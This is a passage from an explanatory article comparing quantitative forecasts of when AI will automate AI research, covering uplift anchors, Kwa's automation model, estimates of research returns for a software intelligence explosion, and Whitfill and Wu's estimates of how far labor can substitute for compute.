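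| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift at automated coder | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | May 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | April 2030 |

Even these rather extreme values give dates only three years apart, whereas the values Kwa tested for the horizon parameter give dates spread over 21 years. The uplift anchor is a clear improvement in that respect.

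Its data are poor, however. The 3.5-month doubling time comes from two surveys of Anthropic employees. In the first, a group selected from the heaviest users of the company's coding agent reported a median uplift of 1.25. In the second, seven months later, the geometric mean was 4. Together, these results imply a doubling time of two months, which the authors lengthened because Claude Mythos Preview was unusually strong for its release date. The surveys used different averages, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The figure of 1.04 comes from a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thinks those results were too low because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part.

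OpenAI's researchers were asked in a survey what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. Their median answer was 30% of their team's compute. In the throughput formula above, with a ceiling of 20, losing 30% of experiment compute reduces throughput by 14%, as much as losing a little over half of the coding labor. By this rough check, the agents would slightly more than double coding labor, which fits Kokotajlo's estimate of 2.

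An automated coder is an AI for which a company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A reader of the August update pointed out that AI could make engineers 20 times as productive and still produce nothing without them. Better surveys wouldn't solve this problem, because the uplift trend measures people and AI working together. The forecast still needs an assumption about when AI can code without people. In the model, this assumption comes from the automation curve, which eventually covers every coding task.

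The third anchor is revenue. So far, the annualized revenue of the leading AI developer has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AI Futures Model extends this relationship and uses a guess of how much a company would be earning when it had just built an automated coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers, neither of which gives much information about research.

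All three anchors gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is weak support because the same people chose the parameters for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but said they might still have favored values that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his parameters for it. Naam has since found much shorter horizons on real research tasks than on benchmarks, which counts against the horizon anchor but not directly against the other two.

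The August update also changed the third stage. The model now includes the time a company needs to train a new AI before it benefits from better software, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. An evaluation by P-Zero Research had the opposite effect, because it suggested that AI's research taste was improving faster than the authors had thought. Lifland raised his estimate of how fast taste improves by about 10%, and his estimate of top researchers' taste relative to the median from 3.7 to 4. If his other December values still hold, each doubling of uplift would take about 7% longer than the last, instead of 20% longer. Kokotajlo's and Halstead's higher estimates, combined with the same β, would make each doubling about 10% shorter than the last, enough for a taste-only singularity. A reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) asked for the evaluation and was told it wasn't public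 yet.

Halstead published his own parameters for the first time. With them, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60%. Since August, all the forecasts have assumed that companies advance as fast as technically possible, so they don't account for pauses or regulation. A commenter on the update pointed out that Lifland's and Kokotajlo's dates were no closer together than before, although Kokotajlo's median for top-expert-dominating AI was less than two and a half years away. One author admitted that this increasingly caused him "angst".

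### The November revision

METR's investigation of Anthropic led to a much larger change. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) reports that all its authors forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Kokotajlo, who had previously expected it soonest, had given a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029.

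METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI was multiplying the speed of progress by about 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. With Lifland's parameters, the model had put AI's speedup of software research at only 1.1 times in December 2025.

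The new evidence therefore concerns the largest item in the decomposition, the two-year delay from weaker early automation. It is also hard to reconcile with the model's compute bottleneck. In the throughput formula, with a ceiling of 20, coding labor would have to rise more than twentyfold to speed up research 1.7 times on its own. That is about the uplift the model's developers expected from an automated coder, which Anthropic didn't have. Even with a ceiling of 201, coding labor would have to rise sevenfold. Perhaps AI is already improving research taste as well as coding, scarce chips hold research back less than the model assumes, or METR's estimate is too high. The first two explanations would make early dates more plausible, and the third would undo most of the revision.

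Outsiders can't easily tell which is right. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modeling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

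## Kwa's eight-parameter model without a task horizon

Thomas Kwa wrote a summary of the AI Futures Model, in which a single horizon parameter can move the forecast by two decades. He then spent about 15 hours building a model with eight parameters and no task horizon, which METR (2026) published in February. His model forecasts the share of AI research tasks that AI can do and makes that share depend directly on effective compute.

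Kwa was a main author of METR's horizon paper, and three weeks earlier METR (2026) had published his account of the measure's limitations. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but the confidence interval ran from under 2 hours to over 20. On visual computer tasks, horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. A horizon of several months is even harder to interpret, because all of METR's tasks are self-contained, but most projects that take people months involve working with others.

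Even a precise horizon wouldn't show how much work AI has automated. If an agent's horizon doubles and it needs help half as often, it will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take a person longer to fix. The shape of the trend is also unclear. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, found that four types of curve fit the results equally well. The 95% interval for reaching a 125-year horizon was June 2031 to October 2033 with a straight line, but July 2028 to March 2032 with a quadratic.

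Kwa thought that even rough estimates of uplift would narrow the forecast more than task horizons do. One of the AI Futures Model's authors doubted this in February, though the two agreed that uplift could plausibly be the better guide by the end of 2026. AI Futures Project made forecasting from uplift its preferred method in August.

### The two equations

The first equation is the usual one for software progress, with labor and compute combined in Cobb-Douglas form. The second gives the automated share of research tasks, f:

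dS/dt = (L/(1−f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E_hac/(C·S))^v)

S is software efficiency, L is human labor and C is compute, so C·S is effective compute. AI can do a fraction f of research tasks. People work only on the rest, which multiplies their labor on each of those tasks by 1/(1−f), as in Amdahl's law. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labor and compute, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. E_hac is the effective compute at which AI can do half of all research tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises with capability. Raising effective compute by a factor of e^(1/v) takes f from 50% to 73%.

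The second equation is a logistic curve in the logarithm of effective compute. It is easier to use when rearranged:

f/(1−f) = (C·S/E_hac)^v

Each doubling of effective compute therefore multiplies the ratio of automated to remaining tasks by the same factor. Kwa's intuition is that once AI does more than half of the research, each further step in capability automates a constant fraction of the remaining work. The left side also equals labor uplift minus 1, the quantity that AI Futures Project extrapolates for coders.

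Kwa describes his parameter values as "basically educated guesses", taken from other models and from asking around:

| Quantity | Assumed value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of S in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| f in January 2026 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Labor's share, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Growth of L | 2-fold a year until 2029, then 10% a year |
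| Growth of C | 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then 2-fold, falling to 1.25-fold by 2058 |

Each simulation draws values independently from triangular distributions over these ranges.

### A run by hand

Suppose that f was 0.375 in January 2026 and that software and compute keep growing 5-fold and 2.6-fold a year, so effective compute grows 13-fold. The ratio f/(1−f) starts at 0.6 and has to reach 99, a 165-fold increase. With 1/v at 2.5, this takes

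2.5 · ln(165) / ln(13) = 5.0 years

The table gives the same calculation for both ends of the range of 1/v. The last column uses a step-by-step solution of Kwa's two equations instead of constant growth. In that solution, growth in compute and staff slows from January 2029, and the other parameters are near the middle of their ranges (β = 0.65, α = 0.21, ζ = 0.69).

| 1/v | Required growth in effective compute | 99% at constant growth | 99% from both equations |
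|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2,100-fold | End of 2028 | End of 2028 |
| 2.5 | 350,000-fold | End of 2030 | Late 2031 |
| 4.2 | 2-billion-fold | Spring 2034 | Early 2038 |

In the middle case, the feedback from automation mostly offsets the rising difficulty of ideas at first. Software growth falls from 5-fold a year to about 4.5-fold by 2029, whereas it would fall to about 3.5-fold if AI's help stopped increasing. The slowdown in compute and staff then reduces software growth to less than 3-fold a year by 2032. The slowdown delays 99% automation by about eight months, and the feedback brings it forward by about as much. Neither effect matters much if 1/v is 1.5, because AI reaches 99% just as the slowdown begins. If 1/v is 4.2, most of the wait for 99% automation comes after 2029, so the slowdown adds about three years.

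### What moves the date

Kwa's median date for 99% automation is in 2032. His note says late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another.

Kwa's simulations typically show research output rising 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035, and most of that rise comes from compute. In the middle case above, compute is about 950 times today's level by the start of 2035, which multiplies research output by about 110. The extra AI labor multiplies it by only 3.7, and the larger human workforce by 1.75. Together they give about 700 times today's output, within Kwa's range. Even if software stopped improving, compute growth alone would bring f to 0.99 around the end of 2045.

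In METR's sensitivity analysis, β and 1/v change the date of 99% automation the most. In the middle case with β at 0.3, software progress speeds up and AI reaches that level in mid-2029, compared with late 2033 when β is 1.

The division between labor and compute has little effect on the date. Moving labor's share from 0.12 to 0.35 changes it by only a few months in the middle case, because the two inputs grow at similar rates. In 2026, automation and hiring together multiply effective labor by 3.3, while compute grows 2.6-fold. In 2030, the factors are 2.3 and 2.0. The growth of research effort is a weighted average of the two, so changing the weights hardly changes the result. If compute stopped growing while automation continued, labor's share would matter much more.

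If both staff and compute stopped growing, and f were close to 1, the growth rate of S would be proportional to S^(αv−β). Growth speeds up only if αv is greater than β, but the largest αv in Kwa's ranges is 0.35/1.5, or 0.23, and the smallest β is 0.3. A software intelligence explosion is therefore impossible within these ranges. The first version of METR's note attributed the lack of an explosion to the form of the model. Kwa corrected this the next day, explaining that the result also depends on the choice of parameters.

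### How conservative the assumptions are

Kwa calls two of his assumptions deliberately conservative. The first is that AI never automates all of AI research. In the AI Futures Model, the automation curve levels off at 105%, so AI reaches 100% at a finite level of capability. With that ceiling, and 1/v still at 2.5, the constant-growth run reaches 99% automation in April 2029 instead of at the end of 2030, and full automation a few months later. This shift of about 20 months is large for an assumption about the top of the automation curve, which nobody has observed.

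The second is that tasks cannot substitute for each other at all. Allowing as much substitution as the AI Futures Model does would bring the date forward by only about three months in the middle case, because α is small and extra labor adds little to research output.

Leaving out research taste also makes the forecast conservative about progress after automation, since much better taste could raise output without more chips. But it could make the predicted date of automation too early. Kwa treats taste before automation as an extension of the planning that coding already requires. If it is a separate skill that AI learns more slowly, coding gains will make AI seem closer than it is to doing the rest of the research.

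The Cobb-Douglas assumption works in the other direction, since it means that a shortage of chips never caps what extra labor can achieve. One of the AI Futures Model's authors had objected that infinite labor would then produce infinite progress. Kwa replied that infinitely many workers could do training runs by hand and write down the best possible AI without any experiment compute. The more useful defense is that labor doesn't outgrow compute by much in his simulations. In the middle case, effective labor grows about 660-fold by the time f reaches 0.99 and compute about 130-fold, a fivefold difference. If labor's extra growth contributed nothing, research effort at that point would be about a third lower. When one commenter replaced Cobb-Douglas with stronger bottlenecks, the date moved by perhaps two years.

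Like Amdahl's law, the model also makes the optimistic assumption that AI does its tasks almost instantly. If AI worked at only ten times human speed, 99% automation would give a labor uplift of 9, not 100. Together, the model's assumptions don't clearly make its forecast conservative. Ruling out full automation makes the forecast about 20 months later, but using Cobb-Douglas may make it earlier by about as much, and missing research taste could make it earlier still.

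### Checking the automated share

METR's *Notes*, a collection of rough research updates, contained no revised version of the model as of mid-November 2026. But in July Kwa (2026) published an estimate that can be used to check f. It starts from the eightfold rise in code merged per person at Anthropic. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and code and other work combine in Cobb-Douglas form, each researcher's output rose by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.8.

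This result barely depends on how well code can substitute for other research work. It stays between 2.75 and 2.91 for elasticities of substitution between 0.5 and 2. If the elasticity were much lower, researchers would spend their time on other bottlenecks, and would write eight times as much code only if AI had made coding more than 23 times faster. The quality of the code matters more. If AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, uplift is 2.3 to 2.7. If AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, a rough figure based on an earlier METR trial, uplift is 1.8 to 2.1.

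Kwa settles on about 2.5, not counting any help AI gives with other work, and notes that some of his METR colleagues disagree. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence estimate of 1.55.

If uplift is 1/(1−f), these estimates put f at 0.6 and 0.35. Starting from the second quarter of 2026, with 1/v at 2.5 and constant growth, f reaches 0.99 in mid-2030 or mid-2031. A large disagreement about current uplift therefore moves the date by only a year.

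The conversion to f matters more, because both estimates measure how much faster each researcher works, while 1/(1−f) measures the equivalent increase in staff. Speeding everyone up helps more than enlarging the staff by the same factor, since extra people partly duplicate each other's work. In the AI Futures Model, a staff working 2.5 times as fast is equivalent to one 6.25 times as large. With that conversion, f would already be 0.84, and AI would reach 99% in early 2029.

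METR's later investigation of Anthropic also points to an earlier date. The AI Futures authors calculated from its results that AI was multiplying the speed of progress by about 1.7. In Kwa's model, this factor is (1/(1−f))^α. Even at the highest α he allows, a factor of 1.7 requires f to be 0.78. With that α, f reaches 0.78 by October 2026 only if it started the year at 0.5 and 1/v is close to 1.5. At constant growth, those values give 99% automation in September 2028. So if METR is right about Anthropic, Kwa's median is probably several years too late for that company, or labor matters more than his ranges allow.

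### Superhuman researchers before 2036

Kwa concludes that in any reasonable model, superhuman AI researchers arrive before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall" or people choose to slow it down. He uses "a wall" to mean, roughly, that growth in compute and staff slows around 2030, nobody invents a better architecture, and companies find no new way to use their resources to improve performance. In his sensitivity analysis, the median date passes 2036 only when 1/v is above 3.6. Raising β to 0.9 gives a median of 2034.

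The claim goes further than the model, which predicts when AI will be able to do 99% of research tasks. A superhuman researcher must also match the best people at choosing research directions, and those choices could be in the last 1%. Under the logistic curve, more effective compute automates these last tasks as steadily as it did the first half. If they instead needed a thousand times more effective compute than the curve implies, a date in late 2032 would move to late 2036, even if progress never hit a wall. That four-year delay follows from the middle case, in which effective compute grows about 5.5-fold a year in the early 2030s. This possibility is hard to dismiss because, in METR's November evaluations, models did worst at tasks requiring judgment.

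The phrase "any reasonable model" is therefore too strong. One AI Futures Model author commented that Kwa's simulations seemed to give an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040. Kwa replied that his overall view was more uncertain than the model's results. But a date before 2036 seems more likely than not if development continues at full speed, and most of the evidence since February has pointed to earlier dates. The exception for a deliberate slowdown has also become less hypothetical, because AI Futures Project published a proposal in November 2026 for pacing frontier AI by reallocating compute.

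## Models of returns to research effort after full automation

Unlike Kwa's model, which never reaches full automation, some models assume that AI already does all AI research, so autonomy is no longer a constraint. The question is then whether ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that the workforce could well grow faster, even with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, estimate how much progress would follow.

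### The threshold at r = 1

If a company halves the compute it takes to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. With compute fixed and people out of the loop, research effort R is then proportional to software efficiency S, so R = kS for some constant k. Putting this into the usual equation for research progress gives

dS/dt = (kS)^λ · S^(1−β) = k^λ · S^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by S gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

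g(S) = k^λ · S^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as software improves if r = λ/β is greater than 1, and slows down if r is less than 1. At r = 1.2, a doubling of cumulative research yields 1.2 doublings of software efficiency and therefore 1.2 doublings of the workforce, so the next doubling of research takes less time. At r = 0.8, the workforce grows by only 0.8 doublings, so the next doubling takes longer.

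Each doubling of S takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 1 and r = 1.2, β is 0.83 and each doubling takes 89% as long as the last. With r = 0.8, β is 1.25 and each takes 119% as long. The table shows the total time if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace:

| Doublings | Gain in software efficiency | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
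| 5 | 32-fold | 1.5 years | 1.9 years | 2.7 years |
| 10 | 1,000-fold | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 9.2 years |
| 20 | 1,000,000-fold | 3.1 years | 7.5 years | 61 years |

At r = 1.2 the equation gives infinite software efficiency after 41 months, which is impossible, so r must fall at some point. The three columns stay fairly close together at first, so a company could improve its software 32-fold and still have trouble telling which side of the threshold it was on. Eth and Davidson think even a "fizzle", in which the loop fades, might bring a year or so of gains at about today's overall pace, without any new chips.

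The AI Futures Model's β of 0.315 would make r about 3.2 if λ were 1 and effort grew in proportion to S. Its median parameters still give no taste-only singularity, because under them effort grows only as S^0.248. The two approaches therefore differ more on how much extra research a software improvement produces than on how quickly ideas become harder to find.

### Estimates of r

Past data can give an estimate of r because steady growth in software requires R^λ to rise as fast as S^β. When both grow steadily,

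r = g(S) / g(R)

Eth and Davidson cite a survey of computer algorithms in general, in which the median efficiency gain on large problems was 28% a year. Over roughly the same decades, the numbers of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4, which they recommend taking "with an especially large grain of salt".

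Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's 2024 survey of methods for estimating idea production includes a figure for computer chess. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, apply similar methods to three fields of AI, measuring research effort by the number of published papers. They also make a separate estimate for OpenAI. The ranges for the three fields are 90% credible intervals.

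| Source | Field | Method | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | Ratings of chess engines against research effort | 0.83 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Efficiency trend against number of papers | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | Efficiency trend against number of papers | Between 1.2 and 1.9 (0.38–2.71) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Efficiency trend against number of papers | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) |
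| Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI, 2022–2025 | Efficiency trend against staff and compute | 0.96 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software | Judgment based on several fields | 1–4, or 0.5–2 with fixed chips |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software | Central value for simulations | 1.2 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models lies entirely above it. Chess has the best data on output, because engine ratings show how good the software was at each date, and its central estimate is below 1. The other fields have only an average rate of improvement, so Ho and Whitfill had to assume steady progress.

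Paper counts also miss ideas that come from other fields. Transformers, for instance, use residual connections, which drew heavily on work in computer vision. The estimate for OpenAI similarly leaves out the academic work its researchers build on. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise r.

Eth and Davidson reach a range of 1 to 4 for r partly by adjusting the historical figures upward. They think r could be up to twice as high after counting improvements in how companies fine-tune and run models, which multiply the gains from better training algorithms. Counting new capabilities, which efficiency measures mostly miss, might double it again. Both adjustments are judgments, and without them the evidence for r above 1 is much weaker.

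### A tenfold faster pace

Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates for the three AI fields, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The growth rate is then proportional to S^0.39, and for it to rise tenfold, software efficiency has to double

log₂(10) / 0.39 = 8.5 times

Each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Rounding up to nine doublings, with 4.5 months for the first, gives

4.5 · (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

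After that, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The result depends on λ − β as well as on r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. They hope that the ratio of the exponents is more reliable than either exponent alone. With λ = 1 and the same ratio, the tenfold speedup takes 23 months. Still with λ = 1, it takes about 14 months if r is 1.9 and 37 months if r is 1.2, the two ends of the range of central estimates. When r is 1.2, the speedup also requires software efficiency to rise a millionfold, well beyond GATE's cap of 10,000- or 100,000-fold.

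But the calculation also starts from today's pace, which assumes that full automation brings no immediate speedup. Eth and Davidson expect one, because a company could soon run AI researchers equivalent to millions of top human researchers. They roughly guess that the doubling time would fall from about six months to one or two months. If the first doubling took 1.5 months, the pace would reach ten times today's in less than five months, using Chan and colleagues' exponents.

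### How many years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden combine three uncertain quantities: the speedup at the moment of full automation, r, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. A year of progress here means the progress that software and compute together have recently produced in a year, but in the simulations all of it has to come from software.

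If effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold a year, it grows about 1,700- to 3,400-fold in three years. With λ = 1 and r = 1.2, software can improve that much in one year if the first doubling takes less than about 1.8 months. Automation would therefore have to make software progress roughly 2.5 times as fast at the outset, which is within the range that Eth and Davidson expect.

For ten years of progress, the first doubling would have to take about 1.3 months. That is only slightly faster than for three years, because most of the later doublings take very little time. But software efficiency would have to rise at least 60-billion-fold, so the limits of software matter far more for the ten-year outcome than for the three-year one.

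### Growing compute in the data

Researchers measured r over a period when companies had more compute every year, and some of what looks like the work of researchers may be due to the extra chips. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI show how much this could matter. In natural logarithms per year, its compute spending grew by 1.3, its staff by 0.85 and software efficiency by 1.1. Compute accounted for about two thirds of research spending, so they give it two thirds of the weight:

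r = 1.1 / (⅔ · 1.3 + ⅓ · 0.85) = 0.96

This agrees with the figure of about 0.95 in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's horizon model. With the same data, the formula without compute would give an r of 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3, which would make an explosion look likely.

If the stock of chips stays fixed after full automation, only labor grows. If labor and compute combine in Cobb-Douglas form, with labor given a weight of one third, the effective r falls from 0.96 to 0.32. Ho and Whitfill apply the same weight to the estimates from paper counts, reducing them to 0.42 for vision and 0.63 for language models. Only the very top of the language-model range stays above 1. If AI labor is a poorer substitute for experiment compute than the Cobb-Douglas form assumes, even a high r would not be enough. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of this substitutability are mixed.

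Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. In the Cobb-Douglas case, if this falls as fast as the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the number of experiments also grows with S, and the factor-of-three cut disappears. This argument holds only if useful experiments can stay small while the best models get bigger. There is some evidence that they can: OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers could also catch bugs before an experiment runs, stop it once the answer is clear, or move to work that needs few chips, such as improving prompts.

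A fixed stock of chips would remove another source of progress. In the past, each increase in scale gave researchers new easy improvements to find, and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that many of the largest gains came from such improvements. Eth and Davidson accept this and roughly halve their range, from 1–4 to 0.5–2. Their cut is smaller than Ho and Whitfill's, and both rest on judgment. Ho and Whitfill suggest an experiment that would help, which would randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and compare how much they improve the software.

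### Training efficiency and the size of the workforce

The estimates for AI in the table measure how much less compute it takes to *train* a model, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on how much it takes to *run* one. Suppose that the workforce grows as S^c instead of in proportion to S. The condition for acceleration becomes

c · r > 1

For example, c would be less than 1 if all software progress consisted of making models smaller without making them worse. A model a tenth of the size takes a tenth of the compute to run. By the usual scaling rule, it also needs only a tenth of the training data, so it takes a hundredth of the compute to train. In that case c is one half and r has to exceed 2, but none of the central estimates from historical AI data are that high.

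Other improvements, such as distillation and quantization (storing a model's numbers at lower precision), mainly reduce running costs. Eth and Davidson therefore expect the two kinds of efficiency to improve at similar rates. Running costs may be falling faster, since Chan and colleagues cite price declines of 9- to 900-fold a year for a fixed level of performance. But cheaper chips and thinner profit margins explain part of that fall, and the speed of the trend isn't enough to estimate r, which also depends on how much research went into it.

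A company can also use training gains to build better AI researchers instead of running more copies. The right value of c then depends on how many ordinary researchers an excellent one is worth. Tadepalli points out that the standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and gives capability its own condition, separate from efficiency. Chan and colleagues cite the same point as a reason r could be higher than measured, because gains in ability are worth more than the model assumes if no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one.

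### Delays and physical limits

The equation also leaves out delays. Experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones, but the equation implies that unlimited researchers would make unlimited progress at once. Economists developed it for research inputs that grow by a few percent a year, and nobody has tested it on a workforce that grows a thousandfold. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative by Phil Trammell that limits how much a sudden increase in researchers can achieve, but its parameters are harder to estimate.

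Training runs are the most obvious delay, because software progress can't feed back into the workforce every few weeks if a new generation of AI takes three months to train. Eth and Davidson answer that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the runs, though each generation would then improve less than it otherwise would. A company that improved training efficiency 30-fold could train a model in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

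Physical limits will eventually bring r down to zero, but progress will stop accelerating earlier, when r falls to 1. Progress would still be fast at that point. Suppose, for illustration, that software efficiency can rise a millionfold before r reaches zero, and that r falls linearly with the logarithm of S. Starting from 1.2, r reaches 1 after only a tenfold gain. Starting from 1.9, it reaches 1 after a gain of about 700-fold.

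Eth and Davidson see no reason why the limits should lie just above the first AI that can automate research. Training that AI will probably take far more compute than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that much more efficient ways of learning exist. Earlier automation would also leave more room for improvement, because people would have made fewer of the possible gains by then.

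Davidson and Houlden estimated how far software efficiency is from its limits using interviews about how much it could improve beyond the level of the brain, and they asked reviewers to check the guesses. In a later discussion, one of the two agreed that the true uncertainty about the limits is much wider than the range in their simulations. A wider range would make very large explosions more likely, so their 20% chance of ten years' progress in one year may be too low if their other assumptions hold.

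## Whitfill and Wu's estimates of how far labor can replace compute

Even a very large AI workforce has to test its ideas, because machine learning methods that look good on paper often fail when someone trains a model with them. If every test needs scarce chips, adding a million researchers would mostly lengthen the wait for chips. The researchers could design better experiments for a while, but ideas keep getting harder to find, so each advance would take more experiments than the last. With a fixed stock of chips, progress would slow down.

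The strength of this objection depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and experiment compute. Earlier arguments relied on figures from other industries. Tom Davidson's essay *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) discusses an estimate of 0.7 for labor and capital in US manufacturing. At that value, unlimited AI labor would make software progress only five or six times as fast as today. Factories aren't much like AI companies, so Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ using data from AI companies.

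### What depends on σ

Suppose that AI can do everything human researchers do, and that the company's chips are fixed. With γ for compute's weight in research effort, Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions under which software progress keeps accelerating:

| σ | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ) · λ > β |
| Below 1 | β < 0 |

When σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion doesn't depend on compute and is again that r = λ/β exceeds 1. When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get *easier* to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed human staff could then cause an explosion too.

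These conditions describe the long run, and the ceiling is high if σ is only slightly below 1.

### Inferring σ from what companies buy

A company that wants to do its research as cheaply as possible will use more of an input when its price falls. The size of the shift reveals σ. With K for research compute, H for staff, w for the wage and p for the price of compute, a CES function implies

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

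If wages stay the same and compute becomes ten times cheaper, a company with a σ of 0.7 will use five times as much compute per employee, and compute's share of its spending will fall. With a σ of 2 it will use a hundred times as much, and compute's share will rise.

Whitfill and Wu collected data on DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year. Staff numbers come from PitchBook, a business database. Wages for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI up to 2018 come from financial statements, and the rest come from job postings, salary websites and news reports. The price of compute is the cloud rental rate for the chips each company was probably using.

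Nobody publishes yearly figures for research compute, so Whitfill and Wu estimated it from training compute. They added up Epoch AI's training compute estimates for each company's models and divided the total by three, the ratio that the press had reported for OpenAI in 2024.

### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways. The raw-compute version uses the equation above. The frontier-experiments version replaces K with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models:

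E = x · K/T

T is training compute, and x is how many times larger the largest run is than the experiments researchers need. If they can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth of the size of the largest run, x is 1,000. The estimate of σ doesn't depend on the value of x as long as x stays constant.

| | Raw compute | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of σ | 2.583 | −0.103 |
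| Standard error, clustered by company | 0.341 | 0.176 |
| Standard error, allowing for errors in the data | 0.657 | 0.419 |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but −0.103 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

The result flips because of one assumption, that a useful experiment must grow in proportion to the largest training run. An invented example shows how. Suppose that compute becomes ten times cheaper while wages stay flat. Training runs and research compute both grow a thousandfold, and the company's staff grows 2.5-fold. Compute per employee has risen 400-fold after a tenfold change in relative prices, so

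σ = log 400 / log 10 = 2.6

But if every experiment now has to be a thousand times larger, its price has risen a hundredfold. The company can still run only as many experiments as before, so experiments per employee have fallen by a factor of 2.5, and

σ = log 2.5 / log 100 = 0.2

The company bought the same things in both calculations. In the raw-compute version, it moved its spending toward an input that was getting cheaper, which suggests that compute replaces labor easily. In the frontier-experiments version, it spent more and more on an input that was getting more expensive, which suggests that it had no alternative.

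The next table shows what each σ implies if AI multiplies research labor by 100 and compute stays fixed. The last column uses the one-third weight on labor that Ho and Whitfill chose for OpenAI.

| σ | Where it comes from | Research effort, equal weights | Research effort, labor weight ⅓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Raw compute | 35× | 20× |
| 1.49 | Raw compute, data from 2020 on | 22× | 11× |
| 1 | Cobb-Douglas | 10× | 4.6× |
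| 0.89 | Raw compute, adjusted prices | 7.3× | 3.6× |
| 0.7 | US manufacturing | 3.7× | 2.2× |
| 0 | Frontier experiments | 1× | 1× |

Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to their main estimates. That is true of the frontier-experiments version, where σ stays between −0.77 and 0.13, but the raw-compute estimate is less stable. With data only from 2020 on, it falls to 1.49 (standard error 0.67), so it is no longer clearly above 1. With a different calculation of compute prices, it is 0.893 (standard error 0.103), which makes labor and compute weak complements and is close to the 0.87 that the AI Futures Model assumes.

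Accounting for software progress could also bring the raw-compute estimate closer to 1. If better algorithms let researchers run the same experiment on less compute, useful compute has grown faster, and its price has fallen faster, than the raw figures show. In the invented example, accounting for a thousandfold improvement of this kind would reduce σ from 2.6 to 1.4.

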